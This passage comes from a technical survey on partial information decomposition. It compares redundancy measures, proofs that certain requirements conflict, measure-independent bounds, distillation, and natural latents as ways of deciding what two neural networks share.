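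RAV is unpublished and exists only as part of dit, a software package for information theory. It adds a variable that is a function of the sources, choosing the function that gives the highest co-information. For the red square, the best function records whether the image is a blue circle, the same variable that I_alpha uses. The definition applies to any number of sources, but its most damaging failure is that it is not monotonic for more than two, as Liardi and colleagues showed with counterexamples. Adding a third network to a comparison could therefore increase what the networks supposedly have in common.

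### Counting the requirements met

BROJA meets 16 of the 21 requirements, the most of any measure, and CCS meets 5, the fewest. The projection measure and the Gaussian deficiency measure each meet 15, and MMI and RDR each meet 14, but these counts should not be read as a ranking.

Counting the requirements that each measure meets gives equal weight to basic and contested ones. The do-calculus measure meets 11 requirements and SX meets 7, yet under SX a network and its exact copy share everything. Most people would consider this more important than, say, differentiability. Meeting independent identity also adds to a measure's count, even for a researcher who thinks that the two-bit copy contains shared information.

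The requirements also overlap, so one design decision can make a measure fail several of them. A measure that allows negative redundancy automatically fails non-negativity of redundancy, both forms of local positivity, monotonicity, a stronger version of monotonicity, and a lower-bound requirement. PM, SX and CCS fail all six for this reason. If someone accepts negative values because sources can mislead, these six failures follow from that choice and are not separate objections.

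Some of the tests don't apply to restricted measures. BROJA passes 16 tests, but only for two sources, while RDR passes 14 for any number. A researcher comparing three models can't use BROJA as a full decomposition, despite its higher count. A dash also doesn't show how often or how badly a measure fails. Blackwell redundancy is discontinuous only under particular conditions, while the maximum-entropy measure gives a network unique information relative to its own copy whenever the network is informative but imperfect.

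### How the measures cluster

Liardi and colleagues also used hierarchical clustering to arrange the measures in a tree, with measures that pass and fail similar requirements on nearby branches. PM, SX and CCS split off first because they allow negative redundancy. The maximum-entropy and do-calculus measures come next because they keep redundancy non-negative but fail monotonicity. The three common-variable measures (the Gács-Körner type, I_alpha and Blackwell redundancy) come after them, and are monotone but can have negative atoms.

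The other eleven measures form the main group. I_min, MMI and RDR are close together because they keep atoms non-negative for any number of sources and depend only on each source's relationship to the target. BROJA, the Gaussian deficiency measure and the projection measure also depend only on these relationships, but they cover only two sources. Of the remaining five, DEP, CT and RAV satisfy identity, while IG and RR don't. CT is an exception to non-negativity for two sources in Liardi and colleagues' table, although they describe the whole main group as having this property.

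About a quarter of the requirements are enough to produce these groups. Some of the others can't separate the measures, because every measure meets them (self-redundancy, symmetry and re-encoding invariance) or none does (strong symmetry). Others sort the measures in the same or nearly the same way. The same measures pass monotonicity and the lower-bound requirement, under which redundancy must be at least as large as the information in any variable that can be worked out from every source. This is partly because monotonicity and self-redundancy together imply the lower bound. The stronger version of monotonicity changes the result only for the Gács-Körner type of measure.

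The clusters largely match the main ideas of redundancy, but a measure's cluster doesn't predict the value it gives. PM and SX differ in only one of the 21 requirements, yet for the red square PM gives 0.561 bits and SX gives 0.123. I_alpha and RAV, which are in two other clusters, give the same value as SX in this case. The Gaussian measure doesn't apply to yes-or-no data, but the other 18 measures give seven different values for the red square, from 0 to 0.561 bits.

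The same thing happens with real data. *A comparison of partial information decompositions* (Kay, Schulz and Phillips, 2022) applied BROJA, DEP, CCS, PM and SX to recordings from 15 rat neurons. The sources were the currents injected into the cell body and into a distant branch of the neuron, and the target was the number of spikes in each 120-millisecond window. Two of the five measures gave much larger redundancy and synergy than the others, along with large negative unique information. BROJA and DEP can't produce negative atoms, so those two must be among the pointwise measures, CCS, PM and SX. The third pointwise measure gave results closer to BROJA and DEP than to its neighbours in the clustering.

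Kay and colleagues also compared each neuron with itself before and during the application of a drug that inhibits the distant branch. The five measures gave more similar results for these changes than for the amounts themselves, except for redundancy, where two measures led to a different statistical conclusion from the other three.

One quantity in the study was the same under every measure, namely the difference between the two sources' unique information. Subtracting one source's mutual information from the other's cancels the redundancy:

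U₁ − U₂ = I(Y; X₁) − I(Y; X₂)

A researcher who only wants to know which of two networks has more unique information about a label, and by how many bits, can therefore subtract one network's mutual information with the label from the other's. This doesn't require choosing a redundancy measure.

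## Which requirements cannot be held together

Some of the gaps in the comparison of the nineteen measures are unavoidable, because two proofs show that certain requirements conflict and no measure can meet them all. One proof concerns labels with several parts, and the other comparisons of three or more sources.

### Adding up sharing one attribute at a time

The target chain rule would let a researcher calculate redundancy about a two-part label in steps, as one can with mutual information:

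R(Y₁, Y₂) = R(Y₁) + R(Y₂ | Y₁)

The last term is the redundancy about Y₂ within each group of images that have the same Y₁, averaged over the groups.

Matthias and colleagues prove that this rule conflicts with local positivity and re-encoding invariance, even for two sources. Their proof uses two independent fair bits as the sources, and its target consists of one of these bits and the exclusive-or of both. In terms of images, suppose the coloured shapes come in two boxes. Box A holds the red squares and blue circles, and box B holds the red circles and blue squares. The label records an object's colour and box, and the sources are again the colour and shape networks.

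Suppose a researcher first measures what the networks share about the colour. The shape network carries no information about it, so they share nothing. The researcher then measures what the networks share about the box, for objects of a single colour. The colour network now gives the same signal every time, so they again share nothing, and the total is 0 bits.

Now suppose the researcher starts with the box. Neither network carries any information about it, because each box holds both colours and both shapes in equal numbers. The researcher then considers the colour of objects within a single box. In box A, every square is red and every circle is blue, so knowing the shape is enough to know the colour. The same is true of box B, with the shapes reversed. Both networks therefore determine the colour, so they share 1 bit about it, and the total over the two steps is 1 bit.

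The two calculations use the same label with its parts in a different order, so re-encoding invariance requires both to give the same total. Liardi and colleagues, who independently found a version of this proof, attribute the conflict to "explaining away", in which fixing one part of the target makes independent sources perfect copies of each other. Mutual information does not have this problem because it involves only one source at a time.

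The table shows what several measures give for this label, in bits.

| Measure | Colour, then box | Box, then colour | Both parts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| I_min and MMI | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| BROJA and CCS | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |
| PM | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| SX | 0.415 + 0 = 0.415 | −0.585 + 1 = 0.415 | 0.415 |

PM and SX satisfy the chain rule, but both assign the networks shared information about colour, although the shape network has none. SX also assigns them negative shared information about the box, which neither network can identify. Matthias and colleagues show that a measure that satisfies the chain rule and does not depend on the order of the parts cannot meet both of these conditions: a source with no information about the target shares none, and two sources that each determine the target share all of it. This holds even if atoms can be negative. CCS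 allows negative atoms and meets both conditions, so it fails the chain rule.

Sharing about a concept with several attributes therefore can't be a sum over those attributes under any non-negative measure that ignores their order. Suppose a study measures what two models share about an animal's species, then what they share about its pose among animals of the same species, and adds the results. The total may depend on which attribute came first, and may differ from the redundancy about the full label. This can happen even when the attributes are independent. In the example, colour and box are independent, and the problem arises because the shape network's signal is related only to their combination. Additive measures such as BROJA do allow simple addition when the attributes are unrelated and each has its own separate signals in both networks.

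### Three bits that do not fit into two

The other proof adds a third network that recognises the box, and the label now records colour, shape and box. Any two of these attributes determine the third. Each network carries 1 bit about the label, but all three together carry only 2 bits, because there are four kinds of object.

Matthias and colleagues compare the sum of the separate amounts with the joint amount. The sum counts an atom once for every single network that can supply it, and the joint amount counts every atom once. Atoms that exactly one network can supply therefore cancel:

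1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = (atoms that exactly two networks can supply) + 2 · (the atom that all three can supply) − (atoms that no single network can supply)

The left-hand side is 1. If no atom is negative, at least one atom that two or three networks can supply must be positive, so some pair of networks shares information about the label.

Independent identity implies the opposite. The colour and shape networks are independent, and colour and shape together determine the box, so the three-part label is the pair (colour, shape) renamed. Re-encoding invariance then requires these two networks to share as much information about the label as they do in the two-bit copy, which is none. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs.

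Rauh and colleagues published the original version of this proof in 2014. Matthias and colleagues show that it needs identity only for independent sources and doesn't need monotonicity as a separate assumption. They also state the original proof's unstated assumption of re-encoding invariance and extend the proof to three or more sources. The conflict doesn't arise with two sources, where BROJA meets all three requirements.

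This affects every claim that three or more networks share a feature. Three networks can appear completely unrelated when a researcher compares them two at a time, even though any one of them could be removed without losing information. Liardi and colleagues cite Rauh's later diagnosis that the system contains one bit of redundant information that is not shared and that no atom of the decomposition represents. With three or more models, a researcher has to decide whether "shared" means that every model holds the same content or that the group as a whole contains redundant information.

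### Accepting that independent sources can share information

I_min, MMI and RDR avoid the three-network conflict because they don't satisfy independent identity. Matthias and colleagues consider this reasonable because the identity property deals with a special case and doesn't extend any basic property of mutual information. They cite an argument by Bertschinger and colleagues that redundancy could mean shared knowledge in the game-theoretic sense. SX measures the information in this kind of knowledge, such as the fact that the object is not a blue circle, so it can detect shared information between independent sources without counting equal amounts of information as the same information.

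Giving up identity means that a positive result no longer implies that the networks represent the same property. It also doesn't resolve the conflict between the chain rule and local positivity. Finn and Lizier's earlier proof of this conflict assumed identity, and they saw it as evidence of difficulties with that property. But Matthias and colleagues prove that local positivity and the chain rule together imply identity, so the conflict arises even without assuming it.

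### Accepting negative atoms

If atoms can be negative, all three pairs of networks can have zero redundancy. Assuming the three networks also share nothing as a group, the equation for all three then balances if the atoms that no single network can supply add up to −1 bit.

Supporters of negative atoms usually interpret them as misinformation, which suits a network that makes errors. These three networks never make errors, and each signal always makes the correct label more likely, so the missing bit needs another explanation, such as the mechanistic redundancy that Ince proposed for a similar case. Matthias and colleagues place the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a measure with negative atoms. Liardi and colleagues add that negative atoms make no sense if an atom is seen as an amount of information that someone could transmit or use.

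### Letting the make-up of the label matter

A third option is to drop re-encoding invariance. Liardi and colleagues describe Chicharro's argument for this, which is that redundancy should depend on what the target is composed of. A label made up of colour and shape would then differ from a four-valued label with the same probabilities, and independent identity would apply only to the colour-and-shape label. This option has some appeal for research on concepts, since researchers usually know what the parts of their labels mean. They can also keep invariance for the networks' activations, because both proofs rename only the target.

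Matthias and colleagues, however, consider re-encoding invariance the least negotiable requirement. They argue that a person's uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature shouldn't depend on whether the forecast uses Celsius or Fahrenheit. To show that the other requirements are compatible, they construct a measure that lacks this invariance. The measure goes through the parts of the label in the order listed, applies I_min to each part given the earlier ones, and adds up the results. It satisfies local positivity, the chain rule and identity.

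For the label (colour, box), this measure gives each network 1 bit of unique information and finds no redundancy or synergy. For (box, colour), it gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. With the three networks and the three-part label, the only two networks that share a bit are those that recognise the two attributes listed last. Whether two models share a concept would then depend on the order in which the label's attributes are listed.

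Averaging over all possible orders would remove the dependence on order and keep both identity and non-negative atoms, but it would violate the chain rule. Each pair of networks would share a third of a bit about the three-part label. The colour and shape networks would still share nothing about the label (colour, shape), even though the two labels distinguish exactly the same objects.

### Atoms that need not add up

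Kolchinsky concludes that the inclusion-exclusion principle, the set-theory rule for the size of a union, doesn't hold for information. For three sets, the rule adds the sizes, subtracts the overlap of each pair, and adds back the overlap of all three. If the three networks have no overlaps, the rule gives a union of 3 bits, which is more than the 2 bits they carry together.

Kolchinsky therefore defines union information, the information available from at least one source, independently of redundancy. It is the least information about the target that any variable can carry while being at least as useful as each source in every decision. Synergy is the information the sources jointly carry beyond the union information. The union information of the three networks is 2 bits, so synergy is zero. Blackwell redundancy is also zero, and no quantity is negative. But each network has 1 bit of information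 that isn't redundant, and these add up to 3 bits, more than the 2 bits in the whole system.

Matthias and colleagues object that the result is no longer a decomposition. They argue that any information in one source is either also in the other or not, so redundancy and unique information must add up to that source's total. Kolchinsky's quantities do satisfy this equation, and fail only to add up to the total for all sources together. That failure may not matter when asking whether networks share anything, but it matters when asking what fraction of the group's information they share.

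Liardi and colleagues also list this approach as a way out of the chain-rule conflict, but it doesn't seem to be one. The argument about colour and box uses only redundancy, so it doesn't depend on how synergy is calculated. Blackwell redundancy is zero if one source is uninformative and complete if each source alone determines the target, so it still fails the chain rule.

### Changing the lattice

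Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, trace the three-network conflict to the assumption that the atoms must add up to the whole. Each network's bit is also available from the other two networks in combination, which gives three atoms of 1 bit each in a system with 2 bits. For the special case where the target is the three sources themselves, they propose a smaller lattice that leaves out every atom that no single source can supply. They also change the rule for the total by subtracting one of the atoms that a single source shares with the other two in combination, which gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 bits.

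They also show that this repair doesn't work for other targets. One example uses three separate sets of three bits, where each bit in a set is the exclusive-or of the other two. Each source holds one bit from every set. The target contains one bit from each set, each held by a different source. Every bit of the target is again available either from one source alone or from the other two together, so there are again three atoms of 1 bit. This time the target's three bits are independent, so the correct total is 3.

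If two systems have identical atoms but different totals, no rule for adding up atoms can be right for both. Lyu and colleagues call this problem subsystem inconsistency. Their *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* extends the result from sums to any function of the atoms, and concludes that no decomposition on a lattice of this kind can work for three or more sources.

That conclusion is too strong. The theorem assumes independent identity, so it doesn't apply to measures such as I_min. Liardi and colleagues point out that the article's proof of the original three-network conflict also requires non-negative atoms, an assumption it doesn't list, and the extended result appears to have the same gap. Blackwell redundancy with the usual subtraction meets all the listed requirements. It gives the same three atoms of 1 bit in both systems, but the atom for information available from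 any two sources is −1 bit in the original system and 0 in the new one, which gives the correct totals of 2 and 3 bits. In the original system, the negative atom makes the same correction as the 2025 article's special rule.

Lyu and colleagues respond by abandoning the lattice and defining the unique and synergistic information of many sources directly. Their measures don't quantify the information that all the sources share, which is needed to support a claim about a common feature. Liardi and colleagues mention a different lattice, by Ay and colleagues, that reconciles identity with non-negative atoms by merging several of the redundancy atoms. It therefore gives less detail about which sources share what.

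### The largest compatible sets

Liardi and colleagues entered the known theorems about these requirements into Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true. They then searched for the largest sets of requirements that don't conflict. Out of 20 requirements, these are the sets that include the Williams and Beer axioms:

| Number of sources | Requirements dropped | Requirements kept |
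|---|---|---|
| Two | Target chain rule | 19 |
| Three or more | Target chain rule, local positivity | 18 |
| Three or more | Target chain rule, strong symmetry, re-encoding invariance | 17 |
| Three or more | Target chain rule, strong symmetry, identity, independent identity | 16 |

Without monotonicity, the chain rule becomes possible. The largest compatible set then has 17 requirements and also lacks local positivity and the stronger version of monotonicity.

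No existing measure achieves any of these sets, which Liardi and colleagues take both as encouragement to develop better measures and as a sign of undiscovered conflicts. There are certainly conflicts that the program didn't take into account:

- The sets of 19 and 18 include both strong symmetry and the Blackwell property, but for the yes-or-no label "red square" the former requires a redundancy of 0 and the latter 0.311 bits.
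- The set of 16 keeps additivity and drops independent identity, although additivity forces the redundancy in the two-bit copy to be zero.
- The set without monotonicity combines the chain rule with the Blackwell property. Under the Blackwell property, an uninformative source shares nothing and two sources that determine the target share everything, and these are the two conditions that conflict with the chain rule.

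The set of requirements that remains without re-encoding invariance may wrongly leave out the chain rule. The theorem that excludes the chain rule assumes that the order of a label's parts makes no difference, but a measure without re-encoding invariance can depend on that order.

### Results that need no choice of measure

Some conclusions hold under every measure with non-negative atoms. For two sources, MMI is the ceiling on redundancy, and co-information is a floor because synergy can't be negative:

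max(0, co-information) ≤ R ≤ min(I(Y; X₁), I(Y; X₂)).

Matthias and colleagues prove that these bounds also hold for any pair of sources within a larger group.

The bounds are sometimes narrow enough to make the choice of measure unimportant. For example, two colour detectors that make independent errors on 1 per cent of images each carry 0.919 bits about colour, and together they carry 0.979 bits. Co-information is 0.860 bits, so the redundancy lies between 0.860 and 0.919 bits. The Gács-Körner type of measure gives zero here, which falls outside this range only because it implies a synergy of −0.860 bits. For the colour and shape networks and the coloured shape, the bounds are 0 and 1 bit, so where the redundancy falls between them depends entirely on the choice of measure.

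If co-information is positive, the distance between the bounds equals the information that the less informative source adds to what the other source provides. A researcher can therefore calculate in advance how much the choice of measure could matter.

For larger groups, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, look for properties of the whole decomposition that don't depend on the redundancy measure. These properties, also known as Shannon invariants, follow from ordinary entropies. One is the average degree of redundancy, which answers the question of how many single sources can supply a typical piece of the information:

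r̄ = Σ I(Y; Xᵢ) / I(Y; X₁, …, Xₙ)

The average degree of redundancy, r̄, is the sum of the information each source carries about the target on its own, divided by the information all the sources carry together. It is 3 for three copies of a one-bit target and 0 if the target is the exclusive-or of three independent bits. The average degree of vulnerability, v̄, is the number of sources whose individual loss would make a typical piece of the information unavailable. It is calculated the same way, except that each term in the sum is the information a source adds to all the others. It is 0 for the three copies and 3 for the exclusive-or.

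The colour, shape and box networks have an r̄ of 3/2, which means that on average one and a half networks can supply a given piece of information about the label. Their v̄ is 0, which means that the group can lose any one network without losing information. People who disagree about whether the networks share anything still get the same figures.

The average degree of redundancy, r̄, also helps interpret the redundancy-synergy index, a common measure in neuroscience. The index adds up the information each source provides separately and subtracts their joint information. For two sources, it is co-information. Gutknecht and colleagues show that it equals (r̄ − 1) times the joint information. If no atom is negative, a positive index proves that at least two sources share some information, and a negative index proves that some information is available only from a combination of sources. However,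 the index gives extra weight to information that many sources hold. If the sources are ten networks, one bit that all of them hold adds 9 to the index, while 8 bits that no single network holds subtract 8, so the index is positive even though most of the information is synergistic.

A similar calculation gives a lower bound on what an entire group shares. Suppose ten networks each carry 0.95 bits about a one-bit label and jointly determine it. Each network lacks 0.05 bits, so if a measure's atoms are all non-negative, the atoms that at least one network lacks add up to at most 0.5 bits. All ten networks therefore share between 0.5 and 0.95 bits about the label.

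## Whether a shared concept needs a named target

All the results so far, including the bounds that hold under every non-negative measure, concern information about a target that a researcher named in advance. One defence of this practice is that systems always share information about something in particular. Two networks may agree perfectly about brightness and not at all about colour, so anyone who claims that they share a concept must specify which one, and the label for that concept is the target. Others hold that a concept is whatever two systems turn out to have in common. On this view, a researcher who names the target in advance assumes what the concept is instead of discovering it, and will find only concepts that already have a label.

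### Distillation with a named task

The first view has a practical use in knowledge distillation, where a small network (the student) learns partly by imitating the activations of a larger one (the teacher). *Quantifying Knowledge Distillation Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Dissanayake, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) treats the two networks' activations as the sources and the correct class of each image as the target. It defines the knowledge already transferred as the BROJA redundancy, and the knowledge left to distil as the teacher's unique information. Several earlier methods use no target in the imitation part of training and instead maximise the mutual information between teacher and student.

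One of their examples shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the teacher holds two independent bits. The first records whether an image contains an animal, which is the task, and 20 per cent of the images do. The second records whether the scene is indoors, which is true of half the images and irrelevant to the task. The student has room for one bit. If it copies the animal bit, its mutual information with the teacher is the entropy of that bit:

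0.2 · log₂ 5 + 0.8 · log₂ 1.25 = 0.72 bits

If the student copies the indoor bit, its mutual information with the teacher is 1 bit. Maximising mutual information therefore selects the indoor bit, which leaves the student unable to do the task. Redundancy about the task is 0.72 bits for the first student and zero for the second, so maximising redundancy selects the first student, as it should. Dissanayake and colleagues prove that maximising mutual information fails in this way whenever the irrelevant part of the teacher has more entropy than the relevant part and the student's capacity is no larger than the entropy of the irrelevant part.

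They also reject conditional mutual information as a measure of the knowledge left to distil, because it includes synergy. If the student holds a random bit and the teacher holds the exclusive-or of that bit and the label, conditional mutual information gives 1 bit left to distil, while BROJA gives 0. The example is less decisive if the student can hold a second bit, because it could then keep its own bit, copy the teacher's, and compute the label from both.

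Calculating BROJA at every training step would be too slow, so Dissanayake and colleagues' method, redundant information distillation (RID), maximises a lower bound on it, I_alpha. A small filter network extracts a summary of the teacher's activations that predicts the label, and the student learns to reproduce the summary. Their argument that this raises I_alpha assumes that the student's errors in reproducing the summary contain no further information about the label, which they don't test.

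The experiments compared RID with variational information distillation (VID), which maximises mutual information with the teacher, and with students that had no teacher. In half of the runs, the teacher was an untrained network with random weights. On CIFAR-10, RID and VID did about equally well with a trained teacher, but VID lost far more accuracy than RID with an untrained one. The table gives the percentage accuracy on two harder sets of photographs, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and CUB-200-2011, which has 200 species of bird.

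| Student | CIFAR-100, trained teacher | CIFAR-100, untrained teacher | CUB, trained teacher | CUB, untrained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RID | 50 | 41 | 65 | 33 |
| VID | 67 | 20 | 70 | 11 |
| No distillation | 43 | 43 | 36 | 36 |

Naming the task partly protects the student from a useless teacher, but RID still scores two or three points below a student with no teacher. With a good teacher, VID outscores RID by 17 points on CIFAR-100 and 5 on CUB. This may be because a good teacher's activations contain helpful structure that the filter discards, which is roughly what the second view would predict, but the study doesn't examine this.

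Dissanayake and colleagues also estimated the atoms for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a trained teacher, redundancy rose during training and the teacher's unique information fell. With an untrained teacher, both stayed near zero. These estimates are coarse. For CIFAR-100, the researchers sorted each network's activations into only three clusters, which can carry at most 1.58 of the label's 6.64 bits. The clustering probably explains the near-zero values too. Even a random network gives almost every image a distinct pattern, so the exact mutual information between those patterns and the label would be close to the maximum.

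The word "transferred" also overstates what BROJA measures. BROJA depends only on how each network relates to the label, so a student that learned from the labels alone could have as much "transferred" knowledge as one that copied the teacher.

### Common information between two variables

In the earlier example, the student copied the indoor bit, so both the student and the teacher distinguish indoor scenes from outdoor ones. A researcher who names the task as the target nevertheless reports that the two networks share nothing. A method without a target would find this bit, and information theory has had two such methods since the 1970s. *Two Classical Answers to “What do Two Variables Share?”* (2026) compares them.

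Gács-Körner common information is the entropy of the largest variable that either source alone determines with certainty. The redundancy measure based on it counts only the part of this variable that is about a target. An example in *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* shows how strict the condition is. Suppose there are four images, and the first network represents only images 1 and 4 identically, while the second represents only images 1 and 2 identically. A common variable must have the same value for images 1, 2 and 4, so it can only record whether the image is number 3. If the images are equally likely, the entropy of this variable is 0.811 bits, while the mutual information between the networks is 1 bit.

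When image 2 appears, both networks' signals show that it is either 1 or 2. But the second network's signal doesn't rule out image 1, and if the image were 1, the first network's signal would not rule out image 4. So both signals carry the information that the image is 1 or 2, but that information is not common to them in Gács and Körner's sense.

Wyner looks for the simplest variable that fully explains the correlation between the two sources, meaning that the sources are independent once its value is known. Wyner's common information is the number of bits this variable carries about the two sources together.

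Suppose two networks detect colour, red and blue are equally common, and each network makes independent errors on 5.3 per cent of the images. Their signals then agree on 90 per cent of the images. A researcher who sees only the signals would get these values:

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Gács-Körner common information | 0 |
| Mutual information between the signals | 0.531 |
| Wyner common information | 0.873 |

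The three quantities always come in this order. The first is zero because every combination of signals is possible. The third exceeds the mutual information because a complete explanation must specify more than the sources have in common. In this case, the simplest explanation has exactly the statistics of the true colour, so Wyner's method recovers the concept without a label.

Researchers can also look for common variables in real data. *Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* generalises the stricter definition to an optimisation over a family of functions, which a network can solve approximately from samples. The method separates what two inputs share from what is unique to each.

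### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, combine the two ideas. A latent variable is one that a model uses internally to explain what it observes. They call a latent Λ natural over two observations X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: either observation alone determines Λ, so that H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

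Mediation is Wyner's condition, and redundancy is Gács and Körner's. If the observations are the activations of two networks, Λ is what the networks share. Wentworth and Lorell mainly have a different case in mind, where the observations are two parts of the world and two agents, Alice and Bob, each explain them with their own latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that someone could translate his concept into hers.

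Suppose every image shows one object, and each half of the image reveals the object's colour and a texture that varies independently between the halves. Colour is a natural latent, since either half reveals it and nothing else connects the halves. Alice uses colour as her latent. Bob uses the colour together with the texture on the left. His latent also satisfies mediation, but it isn't natural, because the right half doesn't reveal the texture on the left. Alice's latent can be computed from Bob's by ignoring the texture, but Bob's can't be computed from Alice's, because the colour doesn't determine the texture.

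By the theorem, this works for every latent Bob could have that satisfies mediation, provided both agents predict the same distribution of observations. For any fixed value of Bob's latent, the two halves are independent, yet their colours must always match. Independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so each value of Bob's latent must correspond to a single colour.

No weaker condition guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of whatever latent Bob uses. Bob could use the whole left half or the whole right half, since either trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be a function of each half, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other.

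The theorem also holds approximately when the two conditions are only nearly met. If Bob's latent leaves ε₁ bits of dependence between the observations, and each observation leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Bob's latent is the bias, which makes the two batches exactly independent. Alice's latent is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this on average, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair. The bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent.

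### If the agents' predictions differ slightly

The theorem requires two networks to predict exactly the same distribution, which trained networks never do. Approximate agreement is not enough, as Wentworth and Lorell had already shown in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Suppose a channel transmits a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output equals the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. But Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty because he sees no connection to explain. Both latents satisfy the two conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, yet they differ by a million bits.

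A commenter on the post objected that Alice and Bob really live in different worlds, and that networks with similar training data may not differ in this way. The objection has some merit, since 50 bits corresponds to odds of about a quadrillion to one. It suggests that the divergence is a poor measure of closeness here, but it doesn't provide a better one. A later post, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, offers a partial fix. If a latent stays natural however one weights a mixture of several models' predictions, it is also natural for each of those models.

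Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) report a related result for neural networks in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* They study models, such as classifiers and language models, that turn a final list of activations into probabilities for a fixed set of answers. If two such models give identical probabilities and their activations use every available dimension, the activations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. But near-identical probabilities don't guarantee even an approximate linear match. They construct pairs of models whose divergence falls from 0.89 to 0.0001 while a score for linear similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, never rises above 0.001. This can happen because a confident model gives almost all the probability to one answer, so rearranging the other answers hardly changes its predictions.

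They also trained the same classifier twice on CIFAR-10. In one run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other, between the cars and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the linear similarity was 0.55. Nearly equal performance therefore doesn't guarantee similar activations. But the result is only weak evidence about whether models with close distributions have similar activations, because the divergence between these two was about 1.1.

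Neither result contradicts the theorem on natural latents, which guarantees only that some function translates one latent into the other. Rearranged clusters still separate the same classes, and a nonlinear function can map one arrangement to the other. But many researchers look for concepts with linear classifiers, which can fail. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) distilled students by minimising the divergence from a teacher's predictions. The students could match the predictions and still lose concepts that a linear classifier could read from the teacher. Matching the raw scores behind the probabilities preserved these concepts better. So even a student that shares nearly all of a teacher's information about the task may not have the teacher's other concepts in a form that a linear classifier can read.

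### The cost of noise

An exact natural latent exists only if the Gács-Körner, mutual and Wyner quantities are all equal, and a little noise is enough to separate them. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) derives an equation for how far any latent falls short:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

Each term on the left is the information about the latent that one source lacks and the other could supply. The last term is the dependence that the latent does not explain. With colour as the latent, each of the two colour detectors lacks 0.171 bits, and the equation is 0.171 + 0.171 = 0.873 − 0.531 + 0.

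For two Gaussian sources with correlation ρ, either source alone provides ½ log₂(1 + ρ) fewer bits about the simplest latent that explains all their dependence than both sources provide together. This shortfall approaches half a bit as the sources become nearly identical, but is zero when they are exactly identical. If the latent can leave some of the dependence unexplained, the larger of the shortfall and the unexplained dependence can be reduced to about 0.2 bits at best.

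The post concludes that two observers with different views never have exactly the same concept. That is true of its Gaussian sources, but the shortfall may not matter much in practice, because it never exceeds half a bit, while the mutual information between the sources grows without limit as their correlation approaches 1.

These errors are also weaker than those in the 2025 theorem, which requires each observation to almost determine the latent. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that the existence of a latent with small errors of the weaker kind always implies the existence of one with small errors of the stricter kind, but they withdrew it in the forum version of *Natural Latents* because of a fatal flaw. The question is still open. In the discussion, one of them says that anyone who applies the theory directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused".

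### Choices that remain without a target

A researcher who doesn't name a target still has to decide what counts as an observation. When each image is cut into halves, colour is a natural latent because both halves reveal it. If the two observations were photographs of the same object under lamps of different, unknown colours, shape might qualify and colour might not. The choice of observations therefore partly determines which concept is found, as a label would, and Alice and Bob must agree on that choice. *Condensation and relevance* describes the strategy as assuming that agents agree on a few given variables, such as instrument readings, to show that they also share more abstract concepts.

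With more than two observations, a natural latent also misses anything that only some of them have in common. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation can represent this because it allows a separate latent for every subset of the observations. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* illustrates it with 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. All the points reveal something about the shape that the clusters share, but only the points in a cluster reveal where its centre is. Condensation represents the shape, the groups and the centres separately, and a natural latent is the special case with a single latent for all the observations. However, condensation guarantees only that one agent's latent for a cluster is a function of the other agent's latents for that cluster and all larger sets that include it, which is weaker than the agreement guaranteed for natural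 latents.

### Finding a variable first and naming it later

The two views are compatible, because a variable found without a target can then serve as one. In the distillation example, the student and the teacher have an exact natural latent, the indoor bit. Redundancy is 1 bit when the target is the indoor bit and zero when it is the animal bit.

Natural latents also make unusually good targets, because the rival redundancy measures can't differ much on them. If no atom is negative, the upper and lower bounds on redundancy differ by at most the information that the less informative source adds to the other. Each source alone determines an exact natural latent, so this difference is zero and redundancy equals the latent's entropy under every non-negative measure. If each source leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about the latent, the measures can differ by at most ε bits. For the two noisy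 colour detectors, with colour as the target, redundancy must lie between 0.531 and 0.702 bits.

High redundancy about such a target is expected, however, because the search selected a variable that both sources carry information about. To learn more, a researcher has to test the variable on new images or check whether a third network also carries information about it. Finding out what the variable means still requires labels or human judgement. Mahner and colleagues computed their universal dimensions first and then asked people to interpret them.

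Some kinds of sharing can be found only by naming a target. The colour network and the shape network are independent, so they have no common variable, and their mutual information, Gács-Körner common information and Wyner common information are all zero. But the BROJA measure gives them 0.311 bits of redundancy about the label "red square".

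## Comparing a model with a person

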